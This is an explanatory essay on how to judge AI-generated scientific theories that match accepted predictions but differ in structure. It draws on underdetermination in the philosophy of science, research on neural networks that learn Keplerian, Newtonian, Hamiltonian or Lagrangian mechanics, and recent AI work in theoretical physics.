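# Judging AI-generated scientific theories that match human predictions but differ in structure

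## What does it mean for an AI's theory to match ours but differ in structure?

A scientific theory's structure consists of the quantities, laws and entities it uses to predict what people will observe. Two theories can make the same predictions with different structures. An early example from Greek astronomy appears in Carrier's *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube*, which takes it from the French physicist Pierre Duhem. In the northern hemisphere winter is six days shorter than summer, so the Sun appears to move faster in winter, yet astronomers of the time held that everything in the heavens moves uniformly. One model had the Sun move at constant speed on a single circle, with the Earth away from the centre. Another kept the Earth at the centre and had the Sun move on a small circle whose own centre travelled round a large one. Around 200 BC Apollonius of Perge showed that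 both models reproduce the astronomical record equally well, so observers on Earth could not tell whether the Sun moved on one circle or two.

An AI system may likewise propose a theory that agrees with the accepted one wherever anyone has checked, but uses different quantities, laws or entities. Someone then has to decide whether to prefer it, reject it or keep both. The shared predictions cannot settle this, so the decision needs other grounds, and the further the agreement extends, the more the decision must rely on them.

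### Three grades of match

In the weakest grade of agreement, a match on available tests, two theories agree on every test made so far, though a future test might separate them. A stronger grade covers every test that is feasible now, given present instruments, money and access. The strongest, empirical equivalence, covers every possible observation, whether or not anyone makes it. Philosophers often use just two grades; Carrier, for instance, distinguishes "temporary indistinguishability" from "in-principle equivalence". The middle grade is still worth keeping separate because it determines whether scientists can currently run a test to tell the theories apart.

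A little arithmetic shows how a match on available tests works. Suppose the accepted law is y = 2x, and experimenters have measured y at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. A rival law is

y = 2x + 0.1x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

At each of the four tested points, one factor in the added term is zero, so the term is zero and the two laws give the same number. At x = 4, the added term is 0.1 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 2.4, so their predictions differ by that amount.

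| x | Accepted law | Rival law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 10.4 |

One more measurement would decide between the two laws, if anyone can make it. Between x = 0 and x = 3, they never differ by more than 0.1. If the apparatus cannot go past x = 3 or resolve differences that small, the laws match on every feasible test, but they are not empirically equivalent, because better equipment would distinguish them. Something similar happened with the particle and wave theories of light. Both accounted for all of geometric optics, but the particle theory predicted that light travels faster in water than in air, while the wave theory predicted that it travels slower. No one could compare the two speeds until the mid-19th century, when the physicist Léon Foucault built an apparatus that showed light travels faster in air, as the wave theory predicted.

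Ruling out one rival law leaves infinitely many others, because replacing 0.1 with any other number gives another law that fits the same four points. A reading of 8 at x = 4 eliminates all of them, but multiplying the added term by (x − 4) produces a new family that passes through all five points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* says more generally that no finite amount of data leaves just one curve. It also cautions that scientists rarely test fundamental hypotheses by drawing curves through points, so the arithmetic alone proves little about physics. Most people would immediately reject the rival law as contrived for some reason other than its fit to the four measurements, but it is not obvious what that reason is.

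The standard example of empirical equivalence comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's book *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton believed that space is a fixed frame, so every body has an absolute velocity, which is its velocity relative to space itself rather than to other bodies. He also took the solar system's centre of gravity to be at rest in this frame. Van Fraassen's rival theories keep Newton's laws of motion and gravitation but have that centre moving at a constant absolute velocity v, with one theory for each value of v.

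No observation can distinguish between them. If the same constant velocity v were added to every body in the universe, the distances between bodies at each moment would stay the same, because everything would shift together. Accelerations would also stay the same, since adding a constant to a velocity doesn't affect the rate at which it changes. Newton's laws connect forces with accelerations, and gravity depends only on masses and distances, so every law would still hold. Clocks, telescopes and astronomers would move along with everything else, so no present or future instrument could detect the difference.

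Acuña, in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*, replies that these theories are not real rivals. The value of v plays no part in deriving any prediction, which strongly suggests that it stands for nothing physical. In a later formulation of Newton's mechanics, set in neo-Newtonian space-time, absolute acceleration has a meaning but absolute velocity does not, so the infinitely many rivals become one theory. The reply works for this example because nothing is lost by giving up v, but it does not obviously work for every example. Newton-Smith and Lukes (1978), in *The Underdetermination of Theory by Data*, discuss a universe whose history repeats itself exactly, forever, along an endless line of time. In the rival theory, time forms a closed circle and each event happens once. Every observation would be the same in both universes, including what people there remember. These two theories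 disagree about the shape of time, so they can't be made into one by removing an unused number.

### Underdetermination

Philosophers call this general problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence leaves open which of several theories to believe. The classic statements come from Duhem in the early 20th century and the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine in the middle of it. Their work conflates the problem of deciding which assumption is at fault when a prediction fails with the problem of choosing between rival theories that fit the same evidence.

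The problem of blame arises because a hypothesis predicts nothing by itself. To derive a prediction, a physicist has to add auxiliary assumptions, such as how an instrument works or what else is nearby. Duhem argued that if the prediction fails, the physicist learns that the group contains at least one error, but the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed". When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and the calculations of Adams and Leverrier led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the predictions, they tried the same repair, proposing a planet named Vulcan between Mercury and the Sun. But Vulcan did not exist; the error was in Newton's theory, and the discrepancy had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's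 general relativity. Quine took Duhem's point further, arguing that people can hold on to any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

Even when no prediction has failed, evidence that supports one theory may support a rival just as well. Duhem pointed out that even a decisive refutation of the particle theory of light would not prove the wave theory, because light might be some third thing that nobody had thought of (philosophers now speak of unconceived alternatives). He was considering a given range of phenomena, and accepted that a wider range might break a tie between theories. Quine made a stronger claim. He wrote in 1970 that physical theories can be "logically incompatible and empirically equivalent", so that even all possible observations would not decide between them. Bergström notes in *Underdetermination of Physical Theory* that Quine later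 narrowed the claim, conjecturing that it held for our total system of beliefs about the world but not for every separate theory within it.

An AI's theory that makes the same predictions as the accepted one raises the problem of how to choose between rivals that fit the same evidence. If somebody devises a test to separate the two, the problem of what to blame for a failed prediction returns, since defenders of the losing theory can try to save it by changing an auxiliary assumption.

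Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, breaks the argument for scepticism about scientific theories into two premises. The first is that every theory has incompatible rivals that no observation could distinguish from it. The second is that only fit with the observations bears on whether to believe a theory. Anyone who accepts both has to conclude that scientists have no good reason to believe their theories.

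The premise about rivals is weak as a general claim. The convincing examples come from highly mathematical physics, and attempts to construct a rival for any theory tend to produce either tricks or the old sceptical worry that some powerful being is deceiving everyone. Many philosophers are content with Philip Kitcher's answer to the sceptic: "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". An AI system that produces a worked-out rival meets the first half of that demand, at least for the theory in question. Whether the rival is serious then depends on the other premise, which concerns whether anything besides fit with the observations can count for or against a theory.

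### The forms an AI's theory can take

Comparing the structures of two theories requires knowing what those structures are. Identifying the structure of an AI's theory may be trivial or very hard, depending on whether the theory is given as an equation, written as text or contained in a trained network.

Equations often come from symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits given data. Ordinary regression fixes the shape of the formula beforehand, such as a straight line, and adjusts its numbers. Symbolic regression also searches over shapes, combining operations such as multiplication, sines and logarithms. The result is an explicit formula that people can, in principle, read. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, warn that a formula that does well between the data points may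 still fail outside their range, as the rival to y = 2x does.

AI agents built on language models now look for equations too, and they run into the same problem. In *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations*, Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga (2026) asked agents to find a formula for how strongly waves on deep water scatter off one another. The agents could check every guess against a program that computed the exact answer for any permitted set of frequencies. But different polynomials hold in different regions of frequency, so a formula can pass every test in one region and still be wrong elsewhere. In 15 of 18 runs the agent found a formula that was exactly right in at least one region, but only four runs produced one that was right in all of them. Most of the others failed to combine the regional formulas or to test over the full range.

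A written theory is closer to what a scientist would put in a review article. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes Theorizer, a system that reads research papers and writes theories, each with a name, a description and one or more laws. Each law comes with a scope (the conditions under which it should hold) and a list of supporting evidence. Theorizer produced 2,856 theories about AI and language processing from 13,744 papers. In social science, *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compares how well language models and human theorists explain correlations in data on how people talk about inequality.

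We can read a written theory's structure directly, but its predictions are harder to pin down because a law may be as loose as "A increases B". Jansen and colleagues had a language model derive predictions from each law and then judge whether later papers supported or contradicted them. For theories that the system drew from the literature with accuracy as the goal, about 90 per cent of the verdicts were favourable, but only about half of those laws had any relevant later papers. A theory of this kind may therefore match ours on the available tests largely because few tests have been run.

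A trained network is the hardest case because we can be unsure both what its theory is and whether to believe it. The network consists of many numerical weights, which a training procedure has adjusted until the outputs fit the examples. It contains no written law, so researchers have to extract one. They can run symbolic regression on the network's outputs, or they can use a linear probe, which tests whether a weighted sum of the network's internal activity yields a quantity of interest, such as a force. But Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that probes may recover many different quantities from the same network without showing which of them it uses. Their own network predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly but showed no sign of Newton's law of gravitation. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes this gap as the difference between predicting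 what happens next and capturing why it happens.

### Candidate grounds for choosing

*Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, gives the best-known list of what might count in a theory's favor, including qualities besides fit. On Kuhn's account, a good theory is accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with the results of existing experiments and observations. It is consistent, both with itself and with other accepted theories about related matters. It has broad scope, with consequences that extend well beyond the facts it was meant to explain. It is simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise be isolated from each other. And it is fruitful, leading researchers to new phenomena or to unnoticed relations among known ones.

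When two theories match on the available tests, accuracy can't decide between them, at least until someone runs a new test. Kuhn warned that the other four values are imprecise and can favour different theories. His main illustration is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, with the Sun there. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the day relied on a stationary central Earth to explain falling stones and water pumps. Simplicity favoured Copernicus in only one sense. He needed one circle per planet, and Ptolemy two, to explain the broad pattern of planetary motion, including the way planets sometimes appear to move backwards. But working out where a planet would be on a given night took about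 as much labour in either system.

Two competent astronomers could therefore hold all five values and still disagree. Many astronomers settled on a third system, Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. Carrier attributes its quick acceptance to the same sort of considerations, because it kept most of what Copernicus could explain and agreed with most of the existing physics. Tycho's system was a sensible choice by those standards, even though it was false.

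## Have AI systems produced such theories?

AI systems have matched the predictions of accepted theories without sharing their structure, but the clear cases all come from experiments on problems that physicists solved long ago. Researchers simulate planets, springs or pendulums using the accepted laws, train neural networks on the results and then search the networks for those laws. They know what to look for because they wrote the simulation. No one in these cases had to choose between the network's theory and the accepted one.

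### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues chose planetary orbits because of their history. In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Later in the century Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a force, gravity, which also accounted for falling bodies and the tides. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict positions would learn anything like Newton's law.

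They used a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with 109 million adjustable weights. They trained it on data from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The network received a long list of positions for each system, a week or six months apart, and had to predict the next ones. The researchers divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and turned every coordinate into a token, a symbol for its bin. This gave 20 billion tokens in all.

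The trained network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that each planet stays where it is.

The simulation left out the planets' pulls on one another because these are tiny compared with the star's pull. Every orbit in the data was therefore a fixed ellipse, and Kepler's and Newton's theories make the same predictions for fixed ellipses. A network could score almost perfectly by using either theory or some other method.

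Vafa and colleagues devised a test, which they call an inductive bias probe, to find out what the network had learned. A learning system that has seen only a few examples of something new must guess the rest, and its guesses reveal which patterns it favours. In Newton's theory, a planet's state consists of its position, its velocity and the masses involved. Someone who thinks in those terms and learns the value of an unfamiliar quantity for one planet will expect about the same value for another planet in nearly the same state.

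The researchers made 100 small datasets. Each dataset assigned a number to each of 100 orbits by applying a different simple, random formula to the planet's state. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset, then gave all the copies the same new orbits. If the network had organised orbits by their Newtonian state, its copies should have consistently given similar numbers to orbits in similar states and different numbers to orbits in different states. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on a simple model that received the state directly, which they call an oracle. The network did much worse than the oracle. Its copies often gave similar numbers to orbits in very different states, and different numbers to orbits in nearly identical ones.

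Experiments with Othello, a board game in which two players place tiles on a grid of 64 squares, hint at what networks may track instead. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on lists of moves until the networks almost always proposed a legal next move. They then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained mistakes, but even the wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the right set of next moves. Two boards that allow the same moves are interchangeable for a network whose only task is to name a legal move, but the answers to other questions, such as which player has more tiles, may differ between them. Networks that scored better on the probe also tended to do better on such questions, which is some evidence that the probe measures something real.

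Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², which gives the force between two bodies from their masses m₁ and m₂, the distance r between them and a constant G. They trained the network further to output forces instead of positions. First they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our solar system's planets and had the network fill in the rest, which it did badly. Next they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and ran symbolic regression on its outputs to find a formula connecting them with the masses and the distance. They repeated the search on five random samples of 1,000 points, which they called galaxies, and none of the searches recovered Newton's law.

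| Sample | Force law recovered from the network |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

These formulas make no physical sense. Three of them leave out distance. The formula for Galaxy 2 always gives a value between 0.54 and 1, whatever the mass, and the one for Galaxy 4 alternates between positive and negative as the planet moves away from its star, although the strength of a force can't be negative. The same search method recovered Newton's law all five times when applied to the oracle's outputs, so the method did not cause these errors.

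Symbolic regression returns its best formula even when no short formula fits, and the result then depends on the particular sample. Its results therefore do not show that the network contained five theories of gravity. The safer conclusion is that no single short law connects the masses and the distance with the forces that the network produced. Vafa and colleagues describe the network as a collection of rules of thumb for particular tasks.

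The comparison with the oracle may also have been unfair to the network. When planets do not pull on one another, a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path at the same speed. The force on a planet does depend on its mass, so no network could work out the strength of the force from positions alone, whereas the oracle was given the masses. The researchers partly addressed this by revealing the true force at two points on every test orbit, which is enough to fix the contribution of the masses and leave only the effect of distance to be learned. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies move and their masses can be inferred from their motions. This time symbolic regression returned F ∝ m₁/e^r. That force does weaken with distance, but it ignores the second mass, and moving from 5 to 10 units away would weaken it about 150-fold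 instead of fourfold.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a list of 450 positions, with the strength of the force given for ten of them and no hint that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' answers for the remaining positions were poor. All three models are now well behind the best available, so these results are weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

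The orbit network therefore matches Newton's theory on positions but lacks its structure. It is a poor candidate for a rival theory because nobody can state what structure it has instead.

### A Keplerian network and a Newtonian one

Ziming Liu and colleagues tried to explain this failure in *From Kepler to Newton*, and ended up with two networks whose structures they could name. They traced part of the problem to the bins. A transformer starts out treating each token as an arbitrary symbol, so it has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. They took the network that Vafa's group had released and used a linear probe to test whether they could read a bin's true coordinate from the network's internal code for it. The R² was only about 0.86. A circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud of points on the network's internal map, and without accurate distances a network is unlikely to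 be able to compute a force that depends on the distance squared.

So they replaced the bins with ordinary numbers. This let small errors grow as the network fed its own predictions back in as input, and the simulated planets soon fell into the sun or flew off into space. They fixed this by adding random noise to the input during training, which taught the network to correct for slightly wrong positions. With the right amount of noise, the new version predicted orbits better than the binned one at every training set size they tried. It still did not represent forces accurately, and the remaining cause was its context length, the number of past positions it had access to.

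In Newton's mechanics two positions are enough. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (Δt)²

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach at its present velocity, and the last adds the sun's pull. For example, a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. It is now at (1, 0), and one step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity, it would move to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun, so it arrives at (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true circle to three decimal places.

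Kepler's approach needs a longer record. Every point on an ellipse with the sun at one focus satisfies an equation of the form r + ax + by = c, where x and y are the planet's coordinates and r is its distance from the sun. Three past positions fix the unknown numbers a, b and c, and further positions help average out errors. The method then predicts the next position by continuing along the curve, without using a force.

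Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for Newtonian and Keplerian quantities. The Newtonian quantities were the components and strength of the force. The Keplerian quantities were the lengths of the ellipse's long and short axes, and a vector that gives the ellipse's orientation and elongation.

| | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
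|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Forecasts far ahead | less accurate | more accurate |

An R² of 0.9 for a quantity that a network is supposed to lack leaves 10 per cent of the variation unexplained, compared with 0.1 per cent for an R² of 0.999. Some overlap is expected because a planet's orbit and the force on it are mathematically related. There is good evidence that the short context favours a Newtonian representation and the long context a Keplerian one. The evidence that each network uses that representation to make its predictions is weaker, because probes cannot show this.

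Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a linear probe finds only what researchers think to look for. They found Kepler's and Newton's quantities because they tested for them. If a network had based its predictions on quantities that no physicist had thought of, the probes would have missed them.

The Keplerian network forecasts better because it fits its curve to 100 positions, so an error in any one of them has little effect, whereas the Newtonian network carries each error into the next step. Liu and colleagues still prefer the Newtonian network. They consider accurate prediction necessary but not sufficient for scientific understanding, which requires finding the simple mechanism that generates the data. They also speculate that only a mechanism will keep working in situations unlike the training data. This second reason is a prediction that can be tested, but the first depends on a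 view about what science is for. Whether simplicity deserves any weight is a separate question.

Mercury's orbit can be used to check this for the two theories. In Kepler's theory, Mercury moves on a fixed ellipse, so its perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, does not advance. In Newton's theory, every body attracts every other, so the other planets also pull on Mercury, and their combined effect turns its orbit by about 530 arcseconds a century, or roughly a seventh of a degree. The observed advance is more than 570 arcseconds a century, which Kepler's theory misses entirely. Newton's theory falls short by about 43 arcseconds, the discrepancy that astronomers once blamed on Vulcan.

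Neither network would predict an advance for Mercury. The Newtonian network learned from orbits around a single sun, and its input does not include the positions of other planets. A physicist who recognised Newton's law in the network could apply it to Venus and Jupiter, but the physicist, not the network, would be taking that step. A sudden change to an orbit would be a better test of the networks themselves. If a collision altered a planet's velocity, the two-position network should predict correctly again once it had two positions from the new orbit, while the 100-position network would still be fitting its ellipse mostly to positions from the old one.

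### A thousand networks and two formalisms

Liu and colleagues chose the context length, so people influenced which theory each network learned. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) constrained the choice of theory less in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*. They built a network that could express many theories of motion, trained it from 1,000 random starting points and compared the results. They call each trained network an AI scientist.

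The two main candidates were the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian formulations of mechanics. Both describe a physical system with one function built from its kinetic energy T (the energy of motion) and its potential energy V (the energy stored in, say, a stretched spring). The Hamiltonian is usually T + V and the Lagrangian T − V. Each formulation has its own rule for calculating acceleration from that function.

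Hamilton's and Lagrange's rules give the same acceleration for a weight on a spring. Let x be the weight's position and y its velocity, and choose units so that the kinetic energy is T = ½y² and the potential energy is V = ½x². Hamilton's rule takes the rate at which T + V changes with x, which is x, and reverses its sign, so the acceleration is −x. Lagrange's rule, in a case this simple, takes the rate at which T − V changes with x, which is −x, and divides it by the rate at which the slope of T − V in y changes with y, which is 1. The acceleration is again −x. Physicists can prove that the two formulations agree far more generally, which raises the question of whether they are really two theories.

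Fu and colleagues named their network MASS, for Multiple AI Scalar Scientists. It works in three stages:

1. For each physical system, a small neural network takes the position x and velocity y and returns a single number, S. The network can shape S freely during training, so S may come to resemble T + V, T − V or neither.
2. A fixed layer calculates how S changes with x and y, and combines the results into 172 candidate terms. The ingredients are four vectors (x, y and the two slopes of S) and six matrices (three kinds of second derivative of S, and their inverses). A term is a vector alone, a vector multiplied by one matrix or a vector multiplied by two, which makes 4 + 24 + 144 = 172.
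3. A final layer gives each term a weight and adds them up to predict the acceleration. All the physical systems share these weights, so the network has to find one recipe that works for every system.

A MASS network's learned theory consists of its functions S and the weights in its final layer. Training rewards accurate accelerations and penalises large weights, which pushes the network towards using fewer terms.

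A MASS network trained on the spring alone predicted its motion well, but the result was nothing like −x. About 42 terms carried significant weight. This is because, for a spring, the second derivatives of S can be constants. Dozens of terms that look different are then all multiples of x, and the data don't distinguish between them.

Fu and colleagues then added five more systems, one at a time: a pendulum, a body falling under gravity towards a fixed centre, a spring moving at close to the speed of light, and two invented systems resembling the fast spring. Three networks that had matched the accepted theory on every earlier test now failed, one on the pendulum, another on gravity and the third on the fast spring. A few other networks did badly on an early system but recovered once a harder one had narrowed the options. The number of significant terms fell as systems were added, but after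 six systems it was still more than six on average, whereas the Lagrangian rule needs two.

The order of the systems also mattered. Networks that began with the spring kept relying heavily on terms containing x. When Fu and colleagues put the harder systems first, the networks relied more on terms containing the velocity or the slope of S. Two networks with the same design can therefore end up relying on different terms because they were trained on the same systems in a different order.

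The researchers classified what the networks had learned by fitting each S to a combination of T and V. They counted a theory as Hamiltonian if the two had the same sign and Lagrangian if the signs were opposite. More than 90 per cent of the networks learned Hamiltonian theories when they had seen only the spring or the pendulum. From the gravity problem onwards, most learned Lagrangian theories.

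A second test measured how well weighted sums of a network's 172 contributions could reproduce the terms in each textbook rule. It covered the three hardest one-dimensional systems and a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. The R² values are averages over the networks that predicted the motion correctly.

| System | R² for the Lagrangian rule | R² for the Hamiltonian rule |
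|---|---|---|
| Spring near the speed of light | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented system | 0.9835 | 0.8205 |
| Second invented system | 0.9306 | 0.8734 |
| Double pendulum | 0.9712 | 0.7317 |

The Lagrangian rule scores higher in every row. The two scores are nearly equal for the fast spring, and the gap is wide only for the first invented system and the double pendulum. To check whether 172 contributions could be combined to fit almost anything, Fu and colleagues tried to reproduce two randomly chosen terms instead, and those fits typically failed.

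From these results they concluded that only the Lagrangian description survives as the problems get harder, and that "two AI scientists do agree", but both conclusions are open to doubt.

The Lagrangian conclusion depends heavily on the coordinates. Hamilton's rule uses momentum and Lagrange's uses velocity. For a slow body with a mass of 1 the two are equal, but near the speed of light they differ. At 0.8 of the speed of light, the momentum in matching units is about 1.33. MASS received velocities, so the simple Hamiltonian rule could not be exactly right for the fast spring, the invented systems or the double pendulum. Fu and colleagues admit that their coordinates "forbid the Hamiltonian expression to achieve low loss" (a small error), and that the shift is therefore not very surprising. They suggest letting the network choose its own coordinates to see whether the preference survives.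 But the coordinates cannot fully explain the shift, because it began with the gravity problem, where velocity and momentum are still equal and Hamilton's rule works.

They also asked whether there might be a third description of classical mechanics and concluded that there appears to be none, at least within MASS. But they designed MASS as a generalisation of earlier networks with Hamilton's or Lagrange's rule built in, and it can only build theories from one function and its first and second derivatives, so it could not have found a theory based on different ingredients.

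The evidence for agreement comes from comparing 50 networks trained on the same system. The researchers fed 512 sample inputs into each network, recorded the contributions of all 172 terms and extracted the combination of terms that varied most across inputs. In most networks, this combination accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation. Its correlation between networks was usually close to 1, or close to −1 where a network had flipped the sign.

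The contributions can correlate even when the networks differ in structure, because in every accurate network they must add up to the true acceleration. Suppose one network predicts the spring's motion by Hamilton's rule and another by Lagrange's, each using a single term. Both contributions are −x, so they correlate perfectly, although the functions and the rules are different. Fu and colleagues note in an appendix that in the simpler systems their combination mainly tracks the true acceleration. The correlations therefore show only that the networks learned to make the same predictions, which their low errors had already shown. Agreement in structure would need a different measure, and the weights varied widely from one random start to the next, which suggests that the structures differ.

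### Theoretical physics in late 2026

These networks were small and specialised, whereas the most capable AI systems now work on physics by writing equations and code, as a physicist would. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 research problems from specialists, none with a published answer. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access but no human hints, got 98 per cent of the final answers right, at an average cost of under three dollars each. Without the web it got 92 per cent. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that the score at first seemed to be nearly 90 per cent. When the researchers showed the model the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it pointed out subtle errors in those solutions.

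All of these problems start from a theory that someone else supplied. In one, the agent has to take a published calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime and redo it in four dimensions. Chandra and colleagues stress that the main aim of theoretical physics is to construct theories, and that a well-defined calculation comes only late in the process. As of October 2026, they had found no notable breakthrough in the field by autonomous agents, whereas in mathematics agents have solved famous open problems. Models do less well on unresolved questions, even precisely posed ones. GPT-6 Astra had the highest solve rate, 14 per cent, on the 82 open problems from mathematics and theoretical physics in *OpenProblemBench* (2026). Four other models judged which problems counted as solved.

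In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into three kinds by how much they change: new solutions or predictions within an existing theory, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. They found AI examples of the first two, including a formula for the concentration of dark matter that came from symbolic regression, but none of the third. They think the difficulty is judging which new ideas deserve years of work, since a machine can generate ideas easily. They also take seriously the possibility that physics itself is the obstacle, because the remaining theories may be too complex or impossible to test.

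One proposed experiment could produce such a theory. Researchers would train a model only on what physicists knew in 1911, before general relativity, and see whether it arrives at principles like Einstein's. The model might reach Einstein's theory, fail, or find a different theory that passes the same tests. In that last case, physicists would have to compare the two theories.

As of early December 2026, no AI system appears to have proposed a rival theory that matches general relativity, the Standard Model of particle physics or any other accepted fundamental theory on the available tests. The nearest case is *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026), which the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran released on 25 November. It sets out a framework for quantum gravity, a theory that would combine gravity and quantum mechanics. Chandrasekaran spent months working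 out several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra, but has not said which parts came from the model. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*, notes that Chandrasekaran also works for OpenAI, the model's developer.

Physicists have no accepted theory of quantum gravity for the framework to replace. Any such theory must still agree with general relativity wherever general relativity has passed its tests, but with a different structure. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the results Chandrasekaran claims. The framework gives a finite answer in a calculation involving gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, where the answer might have been infinite. It reproduces the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, and at low energies it leads to a version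 of Einstein's equations. So far it covers only space without matter.

The most detailed criticism comes from Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), he argues that the paper comes nowhere near establishing a quantum theory of gravity, and that it sidesteps or assumes away the problems that stalled similar attempts in the 1980s. He objects partly to the method, which starts from general relativity and converts its variables into quantum operators. The order of multiplication matters for quantum operators but not for classical variables, so the same starting point can lead to several inequivalent quantum theories. The resulting theory is also not guaranteed to reduce to general relativity in the classical limit.

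Other reactions Zhang collected were mixed. The mathematician Peter Woit saw no substantial progress in the paper. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri saw some, but doubted that a similar paper would have drawn so much attention before the rise of AI. Hontas Farmer, an astrophysicist at Chicago State University, objected that parts of the paper overlap with earlier work and that it makes no new testable prediction.

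## Are they two theories, or one theory written in two ways?

Nobody counts the English and French translations of Newton's Latin *Principia* as new theories of motion. An AI's theory might likewise use different symbols and mathematics from ours but make the same claims about the world. Philosophers call two such formulations theoretically equivalent. There is then only one theory to judge, and choosing between the formulations means choosing a notation.

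This question comes before any weighing of evidence or simplicity. Magnus points out in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals* that if two formulations express one theory, difficulty in choosing between them can't be due to underdetermination. Some cases are easy, such as the example in Frost-Arnold and Magnus's *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination* (2010) of a theory stated in metric units and then in imperial ones. It is harder to tell when the mathematics also changes, as it does between the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian theories that the MASS networks learned.

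### Translating between two forms of mechanics

Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with displacement x, velocity v and acceleration a. The spring pulls the weight back with a force proportional to the displacement, so Newton's law for it is ma = −kx. The Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy:

L = ½mv² − ½kx²

The slope ∂L/∂v is the rate at which L changes with v, and ∂L/∂x is the rate at which L changes with x. Lagrange's rule is that the rate at which ∂L/∂v changes over time equals ∂L/∂x. For the spring, ∂L/∂v = mv and ∂L/∂x = −kx. Since m is constant, mv changes at the rate ma, so ma = −kx.

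To translate this into Hamilton's form, physicists replace the velocity with the momentum p, which they define as ∂L/∂v. Here p = mv, and therefore v = p/m. The Hamiltonian is pv − L, with every v rewritten in terms of p:

H = p²/m − (p²/2m − ½kx²) = p²/2m + ½kx²

Under Hamilton's rules, x changes at the rate ∂H/∂p and p changes at the rate −∂H/∂x. So x changes at the rate p/m, which restates p = mv, and p changes at the rate −kx. Together these give ma = −kx again.

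With a mass of 2, a stiffness of 8, a displacement of 3 and a velocity of 5, L is 25 − 36 = −11 and p is 10. H is 25 + 36 = 61, which equals pv − L. Both forms give an acceleration of −12. We can also recover L from H using v = ∂H/∂p and L = pv − H, so translating between the two forms loses no information.

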